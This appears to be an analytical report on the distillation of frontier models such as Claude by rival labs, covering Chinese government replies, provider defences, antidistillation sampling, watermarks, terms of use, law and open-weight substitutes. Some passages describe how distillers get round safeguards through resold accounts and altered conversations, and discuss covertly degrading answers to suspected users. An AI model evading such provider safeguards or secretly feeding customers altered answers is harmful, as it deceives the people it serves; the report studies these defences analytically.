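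The Chinese government has replied more fully. In July its commerce ministry rejected the claim that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. The ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models during development, in remarks that CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) quotes.

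The ministry repeated both points after the September advisory. It called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The foreign ministry attributed China's progress to technological self-reliance.

This reply is right that American developers train on Chinese models' outputs. The Olmo 3 team, for example, openly used QwQ-32B, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. But those models' makers released them for anyone to download, whereas Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and forbids this use of it. Showing that distillation is common doesn't answer the specific claims about forwarded customers, purchased transcripts and reasoning pipelines. The ministry could not have addressed Anthropic's September account of these, because Anthropic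 published it the day after the reply.

Another part of the Chinese government appears to have taken that account seriously. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the country's internet regulator was investigating whether the two companies had sent users' sensitive data to Claude. Stan adds that the regulator summoned all seven laboratories before concentrating on these two, and that neither company had commented publicly by September 22. If the regulator finds that customers' data reached Anthropic, that would confirm that the companies forwarded requests. The regulator would still have to examine their training data to learn what they did with Claude's answers.

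## Detection, hidden reasoning and altered answers as defences

According to 许, Anthropic concluded in October 2026 that distillers are more interested in the reasoning Claude writes before an answer than in the answer itself. Most of the company's newest defences protect that reasoning. This approach makes sense if rivals mainly want worked solutions to copy, but it does little against a rival that wants exercises or grades from Claude.

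### Encrypted and summarized reasoning

Summarizing the reasoning makes each solution less useful for training, by 8.6 points on SWE-bench Verified in Anthropic's own test. But Claude needs its full reasoning to continue a long task, so Anthropic's API sends it, encrypted, to the customer's software, which returns it with the next message.

Distillers often try to expose the encrypted reasoning by altering other parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a new check against this, which returns an error if the instructions, tools or earlier messages differ from those that produced the reasoning. The check covers every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it covers only accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation among new accounts.

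Several Claude models can reread old reasoning only for the account that created it or a linked account. This should make purchased transcripts less useful, because a buyer like SenseTime would get Claude's commands and answers but not the reasoning behind them.

These measures barely affect the use of frontier models as graders and reward signals. A rival developer doesn't need the hidden reasoning behind a unit test or a score to use it, and Ye and Benton's copied judge learned to grade without that reasoning.

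A provider could also leave more out of its answers, but honest customers need complete ones. Javaheri and colleagues give the example that removing steps from a mathematical proof would hinder a researcher as much as a rival collecting training data. They think restrictions make more sense in a narrow, dangerous subject. For example, Claude Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity requests led Zhipu to give up on distilling it. Refusing a subject should work against every use, since a model that won't write an attack presumably won't grade one either, but it also denies that help to legitimate security researchers.

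### Patterns across accounts

Traffic analysis doesn't depend on what the follower asks for. In DeepSeek's first campaign, Anthropic noticed identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions with unusually heavy use, and traffic on the scale of a large company.

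The main difficulty is linking the accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic disclosed in February came through roughly 24,000 accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies also switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. The agencies therefore want model providers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records.

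Live grading should be the easiest use to recognize. With the settings used earlier, the grader receives 1,024 answers at every training step, in groups of eight per prompt, and then the requests pause while the student updates. A company that tests its chatbot automatically might send something similar, but probably not 500 times in a row. Requests for the model to write tasks are more varied, and a follower needs fewer of them. Agent sessions look much like ordinary programming. Comparing two finished versions of a model takes about 1,000 requests, which two accounts could send without exceeding the February average.

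Javaheri and colleagues favour defences that examine groups of related requests, partly because these could also catch a rival that uses a frontier model for grading. In September 2026 they thought existing systems probably recognized campaigns only after the fact. The next month, Anthropic reported that it had closed tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after they started distilling.

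### Anthropic's October results

Anthropic announced on October 12 that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The figure covers only reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" was 10 to 100 times lower than before. Anthropic gave no corresponding figure for grading or task writing.

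Besides encrypting Claude's hidden reasoning, Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to block requests that try to extract it. Anthropic also tightens usage limits on accounts that keep sending such requests. A request to score a short story or write a unit test doesn't ask for the hidden reasoning, so this classifier isn't designed to block it.

Even for reasoning, a 90 to 99% cut may leave enough traces to be useful. A follower that had been collecting 1.2 million would still get between 12,000 and 120,000, and the s1 project made a large gain with 1,000. The cut would hurt a follower more if it needed traces on many subjects. The cut also applies only to Claude, and 许 reports Anthropic's warning that distillers will turn to less protected models unless other providers adopt similar defences.

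Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that the figure is Anthropic's own estimate. The company acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated, persistent attempt to get around all the protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the results will last. The estimate could also miss extraction that Anthropic didn't recognize.

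Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%, close to the rate for its biological weapons safeguards. If that is the share of legitimate requests it blocks, the company in the earlier example, whose 200 programmers send 60,000 requests a day, could have up to 60 blocked each day. A coding agent that makes 100 requests in a session would have up to a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, errors probably fall more heavily on customers whose work resembles distillation.

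Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, including distillation cases, for which it measures a false positive rate below 0.1%. This adds little to an honest customer's bill. The changes to encrypted reasoning may be a bigger burden for some developers. Many agents shorten long conversations, insert reminders or change tools partway through, and their developers may have to rewrite the code that does this. They can instead have the affected reasoning removed, but Claude may then use many more tokens. People who use Claude Code or Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

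Anthropic says it gave up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. Each trillion tokens would have brought in $5 million at an illustrative price of $5 per million. It acknowledges that doing nothing is easier for a provider, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers.

### Making text worse to learn from

Another approach lets customers see the reasoning but makes it less useful as training data. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed changing how the teacher chooses each token. With the raw scores $z_i$ and temperature $T$ from ordinary sampling, the new probabilities are

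$$q_i \propto \exp\left(\frac{z_i}{T} + \lambda\,\Delta_i\right)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ estimates how much training on token $i$ would raise a student's loss on a chosen task, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the effect. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher samples as usual.

The provider doesn't have the follower's student model, so it makes the estimate with a small model of its own, the proxy. If $\theta$ stands for the proxy's parameters and $g$ for the direction in which its loss on the task rises fastest, a simple version of the estimate is

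$$\Delta_i \approx \frac{\log p_i(\theta + \epsilon g) - \log p_i(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

for a small step $\epsilon$. The first term comes from a copy of the proxy that is slightly worse at the task. If the worse copy finds a token more likely than the proxy does, training on that token would push a student towards the worse copy, so the teacher writes the token more often.

Suppose the teacher gives the right next step in a calculation a probability of 90% and a harmful one 10%. If $\lambda\Delta$ is 1 for the harmful step and 0 for the right one, the harmful step's probability rises to 23%. A long solution contains many such choices, so the teacher's answers get worse too. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, put the original result at about a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and a 20% loss for the teacher. Few customers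 would accept a 20% loss, and Javaheri and colleagues think even 10% would probably be too much.

The altered text can also be easy to recognize. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, found that it often contained nonsensical words and repeated itself, so a follower could filter it out. They describe the provider's problem as

$$\max_{D \in \mathcal{B}}\; \min_{A \in \mathcal{F}}\; L\big(A(D)\big)$$

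The provider chooses altered traces $D$ from a set $\mathcal{B}$ of traces that still look normal, and the follower responds with the best training method $A$ available to it. The resulting student's loss is $L$.

Their own method, TARS, deletes a few sentences from a finished trace and leaves the final answer unchanged. It looks for sentences that the model keeps referring back to, and starts with plans, doubts and self-checks, which guide the reasoning but add no facts or calculations. They report that this consistently lowered students' scores on three benchmarks, using two teacher models and four students of 1 to 3 billion parameters.

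Neither method suits the other uses well. One wrong value in a unit test can make it useless to an honest programmer, and deleting sentences isn't possible when the output is only a score.

### What counts as a successful defence

Libon and colleagues argue that a defence can't be judged without specifying what the follower can do. They describe a follower by the number of requests it can make ($Q$), the number of different prompts it has ($D$) and the service features it can use. Earlier evaluations mostly assumed that the follower makes one request per prompt and trains on the answers without processing them.

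A re-evaluation of antidistillation sampling used 5,231 school mathematics problems and a 3-billion-parameter Llama student. The original evaluation had found that, at the stronger settings, training on the altered text left the student worse than no training at all. Basic cleaning of the text reversed this without extra requests. With twice as many requests as prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest of the five settings. With more requests, an optional interface feature helped it recover at all five. Some providers still offer that feature, but Anthropic has removed it from recent models.

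They also suggest a sensible minimum for $Q$. If a defence makes answers worse, honest customers will ask again until they get a correct one, and a provider should assume that a follower will do the same. For a teacher that succeeds 70% of the time on every problem, this takes an average of $1/0.7$, or about 1.4, requests per prompt. The true average is higher because some problems are harder than others. At the stronger settings, a follower with this budget recovered nearly all the lost accuracy. A stronger defence therefore justifies assuming a larger budget.

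Javaheri and colleagues add that evaluations should continue through reinforcement learning, because a serious rival wouldn't stop at fine-tuning. The earlier academic tests and Anthropic's own evaluation stopped at fine-tuning. In their experiment, a student trained on altered text did worse at first, but almost caught up with a normally distilled student after reinforcement learning. This held even when the defence cut the teacher's accuracy by 30%. The damage lasted only when the defence cut accuracy by 86%, which would also make the teacher useless to customers.

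They conclude that a defence will probably fail if it reveals enough for a follower to roughly reconstruct the reasoning. Like their other results, this comes from mathematics and small models. Neither paper tested a defence against a follower that wanted grades or exercises.

### Altered answers for suspected distillers

The NSA, CISA and FBI advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts. According to Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, the agencies want providers to do this without telling the user when they are highly confident a request is malicious. Because other customers would get normal answers, a provider could make much larger changes than with antidistillation sampling. There is some precedent, since leaked source code cited by Libon and colleagues shows that Anthropic's service had inserted invented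 tools into some Claude Code sessions.

Much depends on how often the provider suspects the wrong customer. Suppose a share $\pi$ of all requests comes from distillers, and the detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of everyone else's. The proportion of flagged requests that really come from distillers is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a developer alters its answers to flagged requests, and its detector flags 90% of distillers' requests ($d$) and 0.1% of honest customers' requests ($f$). If distillers send one request in a hundred, they would receive 90% of the altered answers. If they send one in ten thousand, they would receive 8%, and honest customers would receive the rest.

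An honest customer whose request is blocked can complain or try another model, but a subtly altered answer looks like a normal one, so the customer doesn't know to do either. A programmer given an altered answer might release a bug fix that passes the existing tests but fails in some rare case. A hospital that uses a frontier model to grade its chatbot might keep the less accurate version without knowing that the grades were altered.

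Distillers are more likely to notice altered answers. The agencies report that the Chinese companies check the quality of what they collect to detect countermeasures. A follower's verifier would also reject many altered solutions. Altered tests could do more lasting damage, because the follower reuses them.

In principle, a provider could alter grades too. If it reversed 20% of pairwise verdicts at random, an answer that would have won 70% of its comparisons would win 62%. The better answer would still win most of the time, so the follower could make up for the noise by buying more verdicts. A consistent error, such as always overrating long answers, would be more harmful, but it would also mislead an honest company testing its own product. No one seems to have published an experiment on altered grades.

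### Watermarks

A watermark doesn't stop a follower from training on a text, but it can provide evidence of where the text came from. In one common design, a secret key selects half the vocabulary at each position, and the model chooses the selected tokens slightly more often than chance. Someone with the key can then count them. If $k$ of a text's $n$ tokens are selected ones, the strength of the evidence is

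$$z = \frac{k - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}$$

A 400-token answer reaches $z = 4$ if 60% of its tokens are selected, and about three in 100,000 unmarked answers would reach that value by chance. A single-token score can reach only $z = 1$, as would half of all unmarked scores. Combining thousands of scores would give stronger evidence, but the provider would need the follower's records and would have had to change some of the grades to mark them.

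A student model trained on enough watermarked text may learn the watermark's pattern, which the provider could then look for in the finished model. When a frontier model grades the student's answers in reinforcement learning, the student never imitates the text of the verdict, so it can't learn a watermark that way. Unit tests have less room for a watermark than essays because they allow fewer choices of wording. A long critique has more room, but Javaheri and colleagues note that rephrasing often removes such patterns.

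Published experiments mostly measure how these defences affect copied reasoning. The table's other entries are inferences from how each defence works.

| Defence | Worked solutions | Agent sessions | Tasks and tests | Labels and live grades | Comparisons of finished versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarized or encrypted reasoning | Moderate, but may fade after RL | Partial, since actions stay visible | Very little | Very little | Very little |
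| Classifiers for reasoning extraction | Strong so far, by Anthropic's estimate | Protect only the reasoning | None | None | None |
| Traffic analysis | Useful against large campaigns | Harder, since sessions look like ordinary work | Weak | Best for live grading, weaker for small sets of labels | Very weak |
| Antidistillation sampling and trace rewriting | Weak against a capable follower | Little tested | Little room | Almost no room in a score | Almost no room |
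| Altered answers for suspects | Limited if the follower checks answers | Limited if the follower runs tests | Potentially strong, but untested | Possible, but untested | Possible, if the provider detects the follower |
| Watermarks | Evidence afterwards, if the text stays intact | Some evidence from long messages | Little evidence | None from a single score, some from critiques | Almost none |
| Refusing a dangerous subject | Strong within the subject | Strong within the subject | Strong within the subject | Probably strong within the subject | Probably strong within the subject |

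## Terms of use, account checks and law

Most technical defences protect a frontier model's reasoning but do little to protect the grades or tests it produces. A contract can cover all of these, because a provider can forbid a purpose regardless of the type of output. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all restrict the use of their models to build competitors, but differences in their wording matter for less familiar uses, such as grading and writing tests.

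### What the terms forbid

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bars customers from using Claude to build a competing product or service, including to train competing models, unless Anthropic approves. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's cloud accept the same clause, which AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) bars using the service to develop models that compete with it. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses bars using output to develop competing models, and OpenAI's *Business Terms* has a nearly identical clause.

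xAI is now part of SpaceX and operates as SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI. Its business terms, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), forbid using output to train any AI system at all, unless the customer's order form permits it.

"Build" and "develop" are broad words, so a developer that buys unit tests or scores from a frontier model to improve a competing model breaks Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's terms. Using a frontier model to choose which version of its own model to release is also development in the ordinary sense. Using one to score a finished model for a public leaderboard probably isn't, as long as the developer doesn't use the result to change anything.

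Read literally, SpaceXSI's ban stops a shop from training a spam filter on Grok's answers, even though the filter wouldn't compete with Grok. But the ban doesn't seem to cover using Grok's output to compare two finished versions of a model, because the comparison doesn't train either of them. The company's earlier consumer terms, xAI's *Terms of Service*, explicitly banned distillation and barred using output to develop competing models, which would have covered the comparison more clearly.

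The table applies the current business terms to a follower whose model competes with the provider's. The entries are interpretations of the terms, because no court seems to have ruled on how any of these clauses applies to grades or tests.

| Use of the frontier model | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers for fine-tuning | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
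| Tasks and tests for training | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Grades during training | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Choosing a version to release | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Scoring a finished model for publication | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |

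OpenAI makes two exceptions. Customers may use output to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. They may also use it to develop models that mainly classify or organize data, as long as they don't distribute or sell those models. The second exception may be wider than OpenAI intended. A reward model sorts good answers from bad, so a follower could train one on GPT's judgments, keep it in-house and argue that it is a permitted classifier. The reward model would then score the student model's answers, and those scores wouldn't be OpenAI's output. OpenAI would reply that the follower was still using GPT's judgments to develop a competitor, and an arbitrator might well agree.

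Anthropic's clause leaves less room for that argument because it depends on what the customer is building. The company's help page, *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, lets customers train classifiers, summarizers and search tools that don't compete with Claude, but prohibits general chatbots and models for open-ended writing. The page also prohibits using outputs as training targets, with no exception, even though training a classifier on Claude's labels means using outputs as targets. It doesn't mention grading or evaluation.

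### Breach of contract

A contract binds only those who agree to it. A follower accepts the terms when it opens an account, but a developer doesn't promise OpenAI anything by downloading UltraFeedback or the Tülu 3 data. Even an OpenAI customer might be free to train on these datasets, because under the services agreement, responses generated for other users aren't that customer's output.

Anthropic's terms also forbid helping a third party build a competitor, so Anthropic may have a claim against a customer who sells session logs for that purpose. It could try to sue a buyer who knowingly encouraged the breach, but it would have to prove what the buyer knew.

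Winning a lawsuit may bring in little money. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. If a follower bought only the $21,760 grading run in the earlier example, Anthropic could recover at most $21,760. California law, which governs most of these contracts, restricts such limits for deliberate harm but generally allows them for a breach of contract alone. OpenAI could recover more, because its agreement allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions on use and removes the cap on damages for wilful misconduct.

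Both companies send most disputes to arbitration but can still seek a court order to stop the misuse. That order would be hard to enforce against a lab in China with no business in the United States.

Providers have mostly enforced their terms by withdrawing service. Anthropic blocked OpenAI from its coding models in August 2025, alleging a breach of its terms, and later cut off xAI too, according to *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI's Models*. In August 2026, after SpaceX acquired the coding tool Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor with models, proposing an end date of November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) cites Elon Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms.

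Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, according to TokenFeed's *Elon Musk confirms xAI trained Grok on OpenAI's models*. He added that using other AIs to validate one's own is standard practice. Validation could mean a safety test, a published comparison or a decision about which version to keep, and the terms of use arguably treat these differently.

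### Copyright, trade secrets and computer misuse

Copyright applies even to people who never signed a contract, so it could in principle apply to a developer who finds the data later. In the closest recent case, the start-up ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search tool, but Thomson Reuters, which owns the competing service Westlaw, refused it a licence. ROSS then bought training material from a contractor that had drawn on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law. On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that this was not fair use, as The Rio Times reported in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

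The facts resemble distillation because ROSS trained a competing product on material that Westlaw's owner had refused to license, and got that material through a third party. But people wrote Westlaw's summaries, and US copyright protects only works with a human author, as another federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). If nobody owns the copyright in Claude's answers, a rival that trains on them doesn't need fair use as a defence. The Third Circuit also distinguished ROSS's search tool from generative AI, so its decision doesn't settle whether training a chatbot on protected text is fair use.

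Anthropic and OpenAI have weakened their own copyright claims over model outputs by assigning whatever rights they have in them to the customer, although Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms. A copyright claim would be weakest for grades, because a score such as seven out of ten is too short to protect and the model being trained never reproduces it.

Trade secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. An answer sent to a paying customer hardly fits that description, and Anthropic's terms treat it as the customer's confidential information. Encrypted reasoning is more likely to qualify. US law lets people discover a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully, but not by misrepresentation, so a follower's use of fake accounts would help the provider's case. A claim can also be brought against a later buyer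 who knew, or should have known, that someone had obtained the secret improperly. Trade secret law would do little against a follower that asked for unit tests, because these normally contain nothing secret.

The main US law on computer misuse, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes unauthorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person entitled to see certain information doesn't break that law merely by obtaining it for a forbidden purpose. A paying customer who trains a rival model on a provider's outputs is in a similar position. The provider has a stronger case if it has closed the customer's accounts and the customer comes back under false names.

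### Regional bans and the resale market

Providers also restrict where customers may use their models, and the leading American services are closed to users in mainland China. Anthropic's terms require customers to help verify their identity. Other barriers include blocks on connections from unsupported countries, checks on phone numbers and payment cards, and live biometric checks.

*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare article, draws on research by Zilan Qian to describe the grey market that has developed around these controls. Intermediaries supply accounts, payment and identities, and relay customers' requests to the American service. Some recruit people in low-income countries to pass identity checks in person. A provider can therefore confirm that a real person opened an account without learning who is using it.

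Many of the people who buy Claude access from resellers are professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who just want to use the model. They pay as much as 70 to 90% less than the official price, partly because resellers also sell logs of customers' requests and the model's answers to Chinese model developers. Distillation data is a by-product of this trade, so the trade would continue even if no laboratory wanted the data.

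Some resellers also charge for a frontier model and secretly use a cheaper one, so a log sold as Claude's work may contain answers from an open-weight model that the follower could have run itself. Logs also can't replace a live grader, because the original customers never asked Claude to grade the follower's student. A follower that wants grades needs its own access, which it can buy in the same market.

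Uren expects sellers to adjust to anything short of an outright ban. The US government imposed export controls on Claude Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic announced on June 30 that the government had lifted them. Uren thinks the controls would probably have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they effectively stopped everyone from using the models. Stricter identity checks are less disruptive, but they also deter honest customers.

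### Washington's response in 2026

The White House set out its position on April 23 in a memorandum signed by Michael Kratsios, the director of its science and technology office, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The government promised to share information with companies, help them develop good defences and "explore" ways of holding foreign actors accountable. Uren was unimpressed, noting that the government had promised only to explore measures.

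The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS, explains how the bill would work. The Commerce Department would identify foreign entities that extract capabilities from American models, and a committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The president could also choose to impose financial sanctions. The bill covers networks that supply fraudulent accounts as well as the laboratories, which makes sense because one network can serve many laboratories.

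Four senators, including the Republican Bill Hagerty and the Democrat Andy Kim, introduced a separate bill on August 5, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act* (2026). Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed American models. That phrase describes copied reasoning better than it describes purchased unit tests or grades. The latest action in GovInfo's record of the bill (2026) is its referral to the Senate Banking Committee the same day.

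In June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department was about to sanction more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, by adding them to the Entity List, according to Uren. The administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. By mid-October it still hadn't listed any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026). Anthropic has pointed out that Alibaba has a New York stock listing and does business in the United States, so sanctions could hurt it. But sanctions would also affect the wider trade relationship, so Uren doubts they will happen.

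A milder bill followed on October 22. Johnson (2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*) reports that the bill would have the federal standards agency, NIST, help companies counter distillation attacks. On November 15, Hansen (2026, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*) was still urging the government to pass the House bill and put the laboratories on the Entity List. As of early December, none of the three bills appears to have become law, and there is no sign of sanctions over distillation. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

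### The case against strict enforcement

Academic and open projects that train on proprietary models' answers, as Tülu 3 did, have the most to lose from strict enforcement. Whether a free research model "competes" with ChatGPT is debatable, but a university can't easily afford to settle the question in arbitration. Providers could exempt such work with written permission, which Anthropic's terms allow.

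Broad wording also covers things that providers encourage. OpenAI prescribes GPT-4.1 as the grader for HealthBench. If a rival grades its model this way and uses the scores to pick a version, it has, on a literal reading, used OpenAI's output to develop a competitor. OpenAI presumably doesn't mind, but its agreement has no exception for this. If ordinary evaluation breaks the rules, the provider can choose whom to punish, and the companies that have lost access so far include its direct competitors.

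The US government has a similar problem, because it distils commercial models itself. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) reports that these models refuse up to 98% of operationally relevant military queries, which gives agencies a reason to train around the refusals. The Center considers distilling lawfully purchased models entirely different from fraudulent extraction, and wants Congress to write that distinction into the House bill. The change would protect the military, and would also protect honest researchers if Congress extended it to them. But if the law covered only fraud, providers would have to rely on their contracts to stop a rival that distilled their models under its real name.

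AI companies' own history makes their complaints harder to accept. *Elon Musk testifies that xAI trained Grok on OpenAI models* notes the irony that frontier laboratories bent copyright rules, and allegedly broke them, to get training data. A company that defends training on other people's books as fair use can't easily call it theft when someone trains on text that nobody owns. Google's terms are similarly one-sided. They let Google use most free customers' requests and Gemini's responses to improve its models, but bar those customers from using Gemini to develop competing ones.

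Still, a rival developer that opened an account agreed to the provider's terms, while most people whose web pages ended up in training data had no agreement with the companies that took them. That agreement is a good reason to enforce the terms against the developer, even if the provider's own training was unlawful. It is a much weaker reason to punish a student who downloads a public dataset of model outputs years later.

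## Open-weight models as replacement teachers and judges

If a provider permanently cuts off a follower's access, how much the follower loses depends on how well it can replace the provider's models. The obvious replacement is an open-weight model, which no provider can withdraw once people have downloaded it. Several research groups have swapped a proprietary teacher or judge for an open-weight one and kept the rest of the training the same. In most of these tests, the student did about as well as it had with the proprietary model, or better.

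### Replacing the teacher

The clearest comparisons concern agent sessions. Shen and colleagues ran the same pipeline with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the open-weight GLM-4.5-Air as teachers, and trained on just under 5,000 sessions from each. Raoof and colleagues collected 10,000 sessions from each of five teachers, and Yang, Tao and colleagues collected 8,100 from each of four.

| Test | Proprietary teacher | Its student | Best open-weight teacher | Its student |
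|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 30.0% | GLM-4.5-Air | 38.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.7% | Kimi K2.5 | 33.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 3.8% | GLM 4.7 | 8.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.6% |

Raoof and colleagues compared four open-weight teachers with one proprietary teacher, GPT-5.3-Codex. With four candidates, the best open-weight teacher could have come out ahead partly by luck, but even the weakest produced a better student than GPT-5.3-Codex did on all three of the project's main tests.

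Developers may prefer open-weight teachers partly because frontier providers withhold their models' full reasoning. GLM-4.5-Air solves about as many software tasks as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but its reasoning traces are longer and more elaborate. When Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning from 4,200 GLM sessions and left only the tool calls, the student model's score fell from 41% to 23%. No one seems to have published a comparison of a frontier model's full reasoning with an open-weight model's, and a developer that obtained the full frontier reasoning might well prefer the frontier model as a teacher.

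How a follower prompts the teacher also matters. Yang, Tao and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6 to inspect the files thoroughly before changing anything, then collected new sessions on the same tasks. The student's score rose to 19.5%, closing most of the gap with DeepSeek's student.

For reasoning solutions, the direct evidence comes from older models. *Probing to Refine* (2026) replaced Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with Meta's Llama 3 70B as the teacher, and the students' results with the two teachers were typically within 1 to 2% of each other. Both teachers date from 2024, and most reasoning datasets since then have used open-weight teachers from the start, so their makers had no proprietary baseline to compare with.

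Developers have to test open-weight models to find the best teacher. Guha and colleagues preferred QwQ-32B to DeepSeek R1, but *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reused questions from their project and found that an updated R1 was the best of three teachers and QwQ-32B the worst. In *SWE-growth* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved the most tasks, but its student scored 31.1%, compared with 31.7% for the student of the cheaper Qwen3.6. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), several teachers answered the same prompts. Kimi K3 scored highest but produced the weakest student, which copied the length of Kimi K3's reasoning but not its accuracy.

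A stronger teacher can still help. The French company Mistral distils its own models, and *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that a larger, more capable teacher gave worse results than a smaller one in pretraining but better results in post-training.

### Replacing the judge

JudgeBench tests judges on pairs of answers to hard questions where only one answer is correct. On RewardBench 2, judges usually have to pick the best of four answers. According to *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the general-purpose Qwen3-32B scored 61.5% on JudgeBench and 73.2% on RewardBench 2, while Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model a quarter the size, scored 76.4% and 87.6%. A developer replacing a frontier judge may therefore do better with a small model trained to judge than with a larger general-purpose one.

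Other benchmarks compare open-weight and proprietary judges directly, and the results depend on the material being judged. *RankJudge* (2026) rated 21 judges of multi-turn conversations on an Elo scale. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 1959, and GPT-5.5 scored 1867, while the open-weight Gemma-4-31B scored 1695 at less than a tenth of Gemini's price. The 264-point gap implies that Gemini would win about 82% of matches against Gemma, so a follower that judges long conversations would get noticeably worse judgments by switching. But Gemma scored well above Claude Opus 4.7, at 1510. For recordings of models operating a computer, *OSReward* (2026) found that the best open-weight judges scored slightly below the best proprietary ones, and that a trained judge with 9 billion parameters matched the proprietary average.

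Switching to an open-weight judge also doesn't necessarily change scores more than switching between American providers. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges graded the same saved answers from 14 models. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an average of 68.1%, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b 64.3% and GPT-5.5 61.2%. *ProactBench* (2026) tested whether models offer help that users haven't asked for. On one part of the test, GPT-5.5 came first under all three judges tried, leading by 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with the open-weight Kimi K2.6. A follower would have picked the same winner with any of these judges, but if the true lead had been smaller, the choice of judge could easily have changed the winner.

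Two experiments compared judges for reinforcement learning. In the QUBRIC experiment, training with Claude as the live grader gave slightly worse results than training with its replacement. *DR Tulu* (2025) trained a research agent with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-4.1 writing the rubrics, then repeated the run with Qwen3-8B in both roles. The agent averaged 59.6 with the GPT models and 58.3 with Qwen. Qwen3-8B is a small model, and a stronger open-weight judge might have closed that gap. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compared graders on 40 medical answers. On average, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the reference judgements slightly better than GPT-4.1 Mini did, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.64, but GPT-4.1 Mini was better at deciding whether an answer met a rubric.

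### A good judge that made a bad reward

Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, trained a 26-billion-parameter judge that scored 88.3 on one part of JudgeBench and 90.8 on RM-Bench. The reference judge, a 235-billion-parameter version of the open-weight Qwen3, scored 87.4 and 87.3. These results show how well a small trained judge can do against a larger open-weight model, but they don't show how it compares with Claude or GPT.

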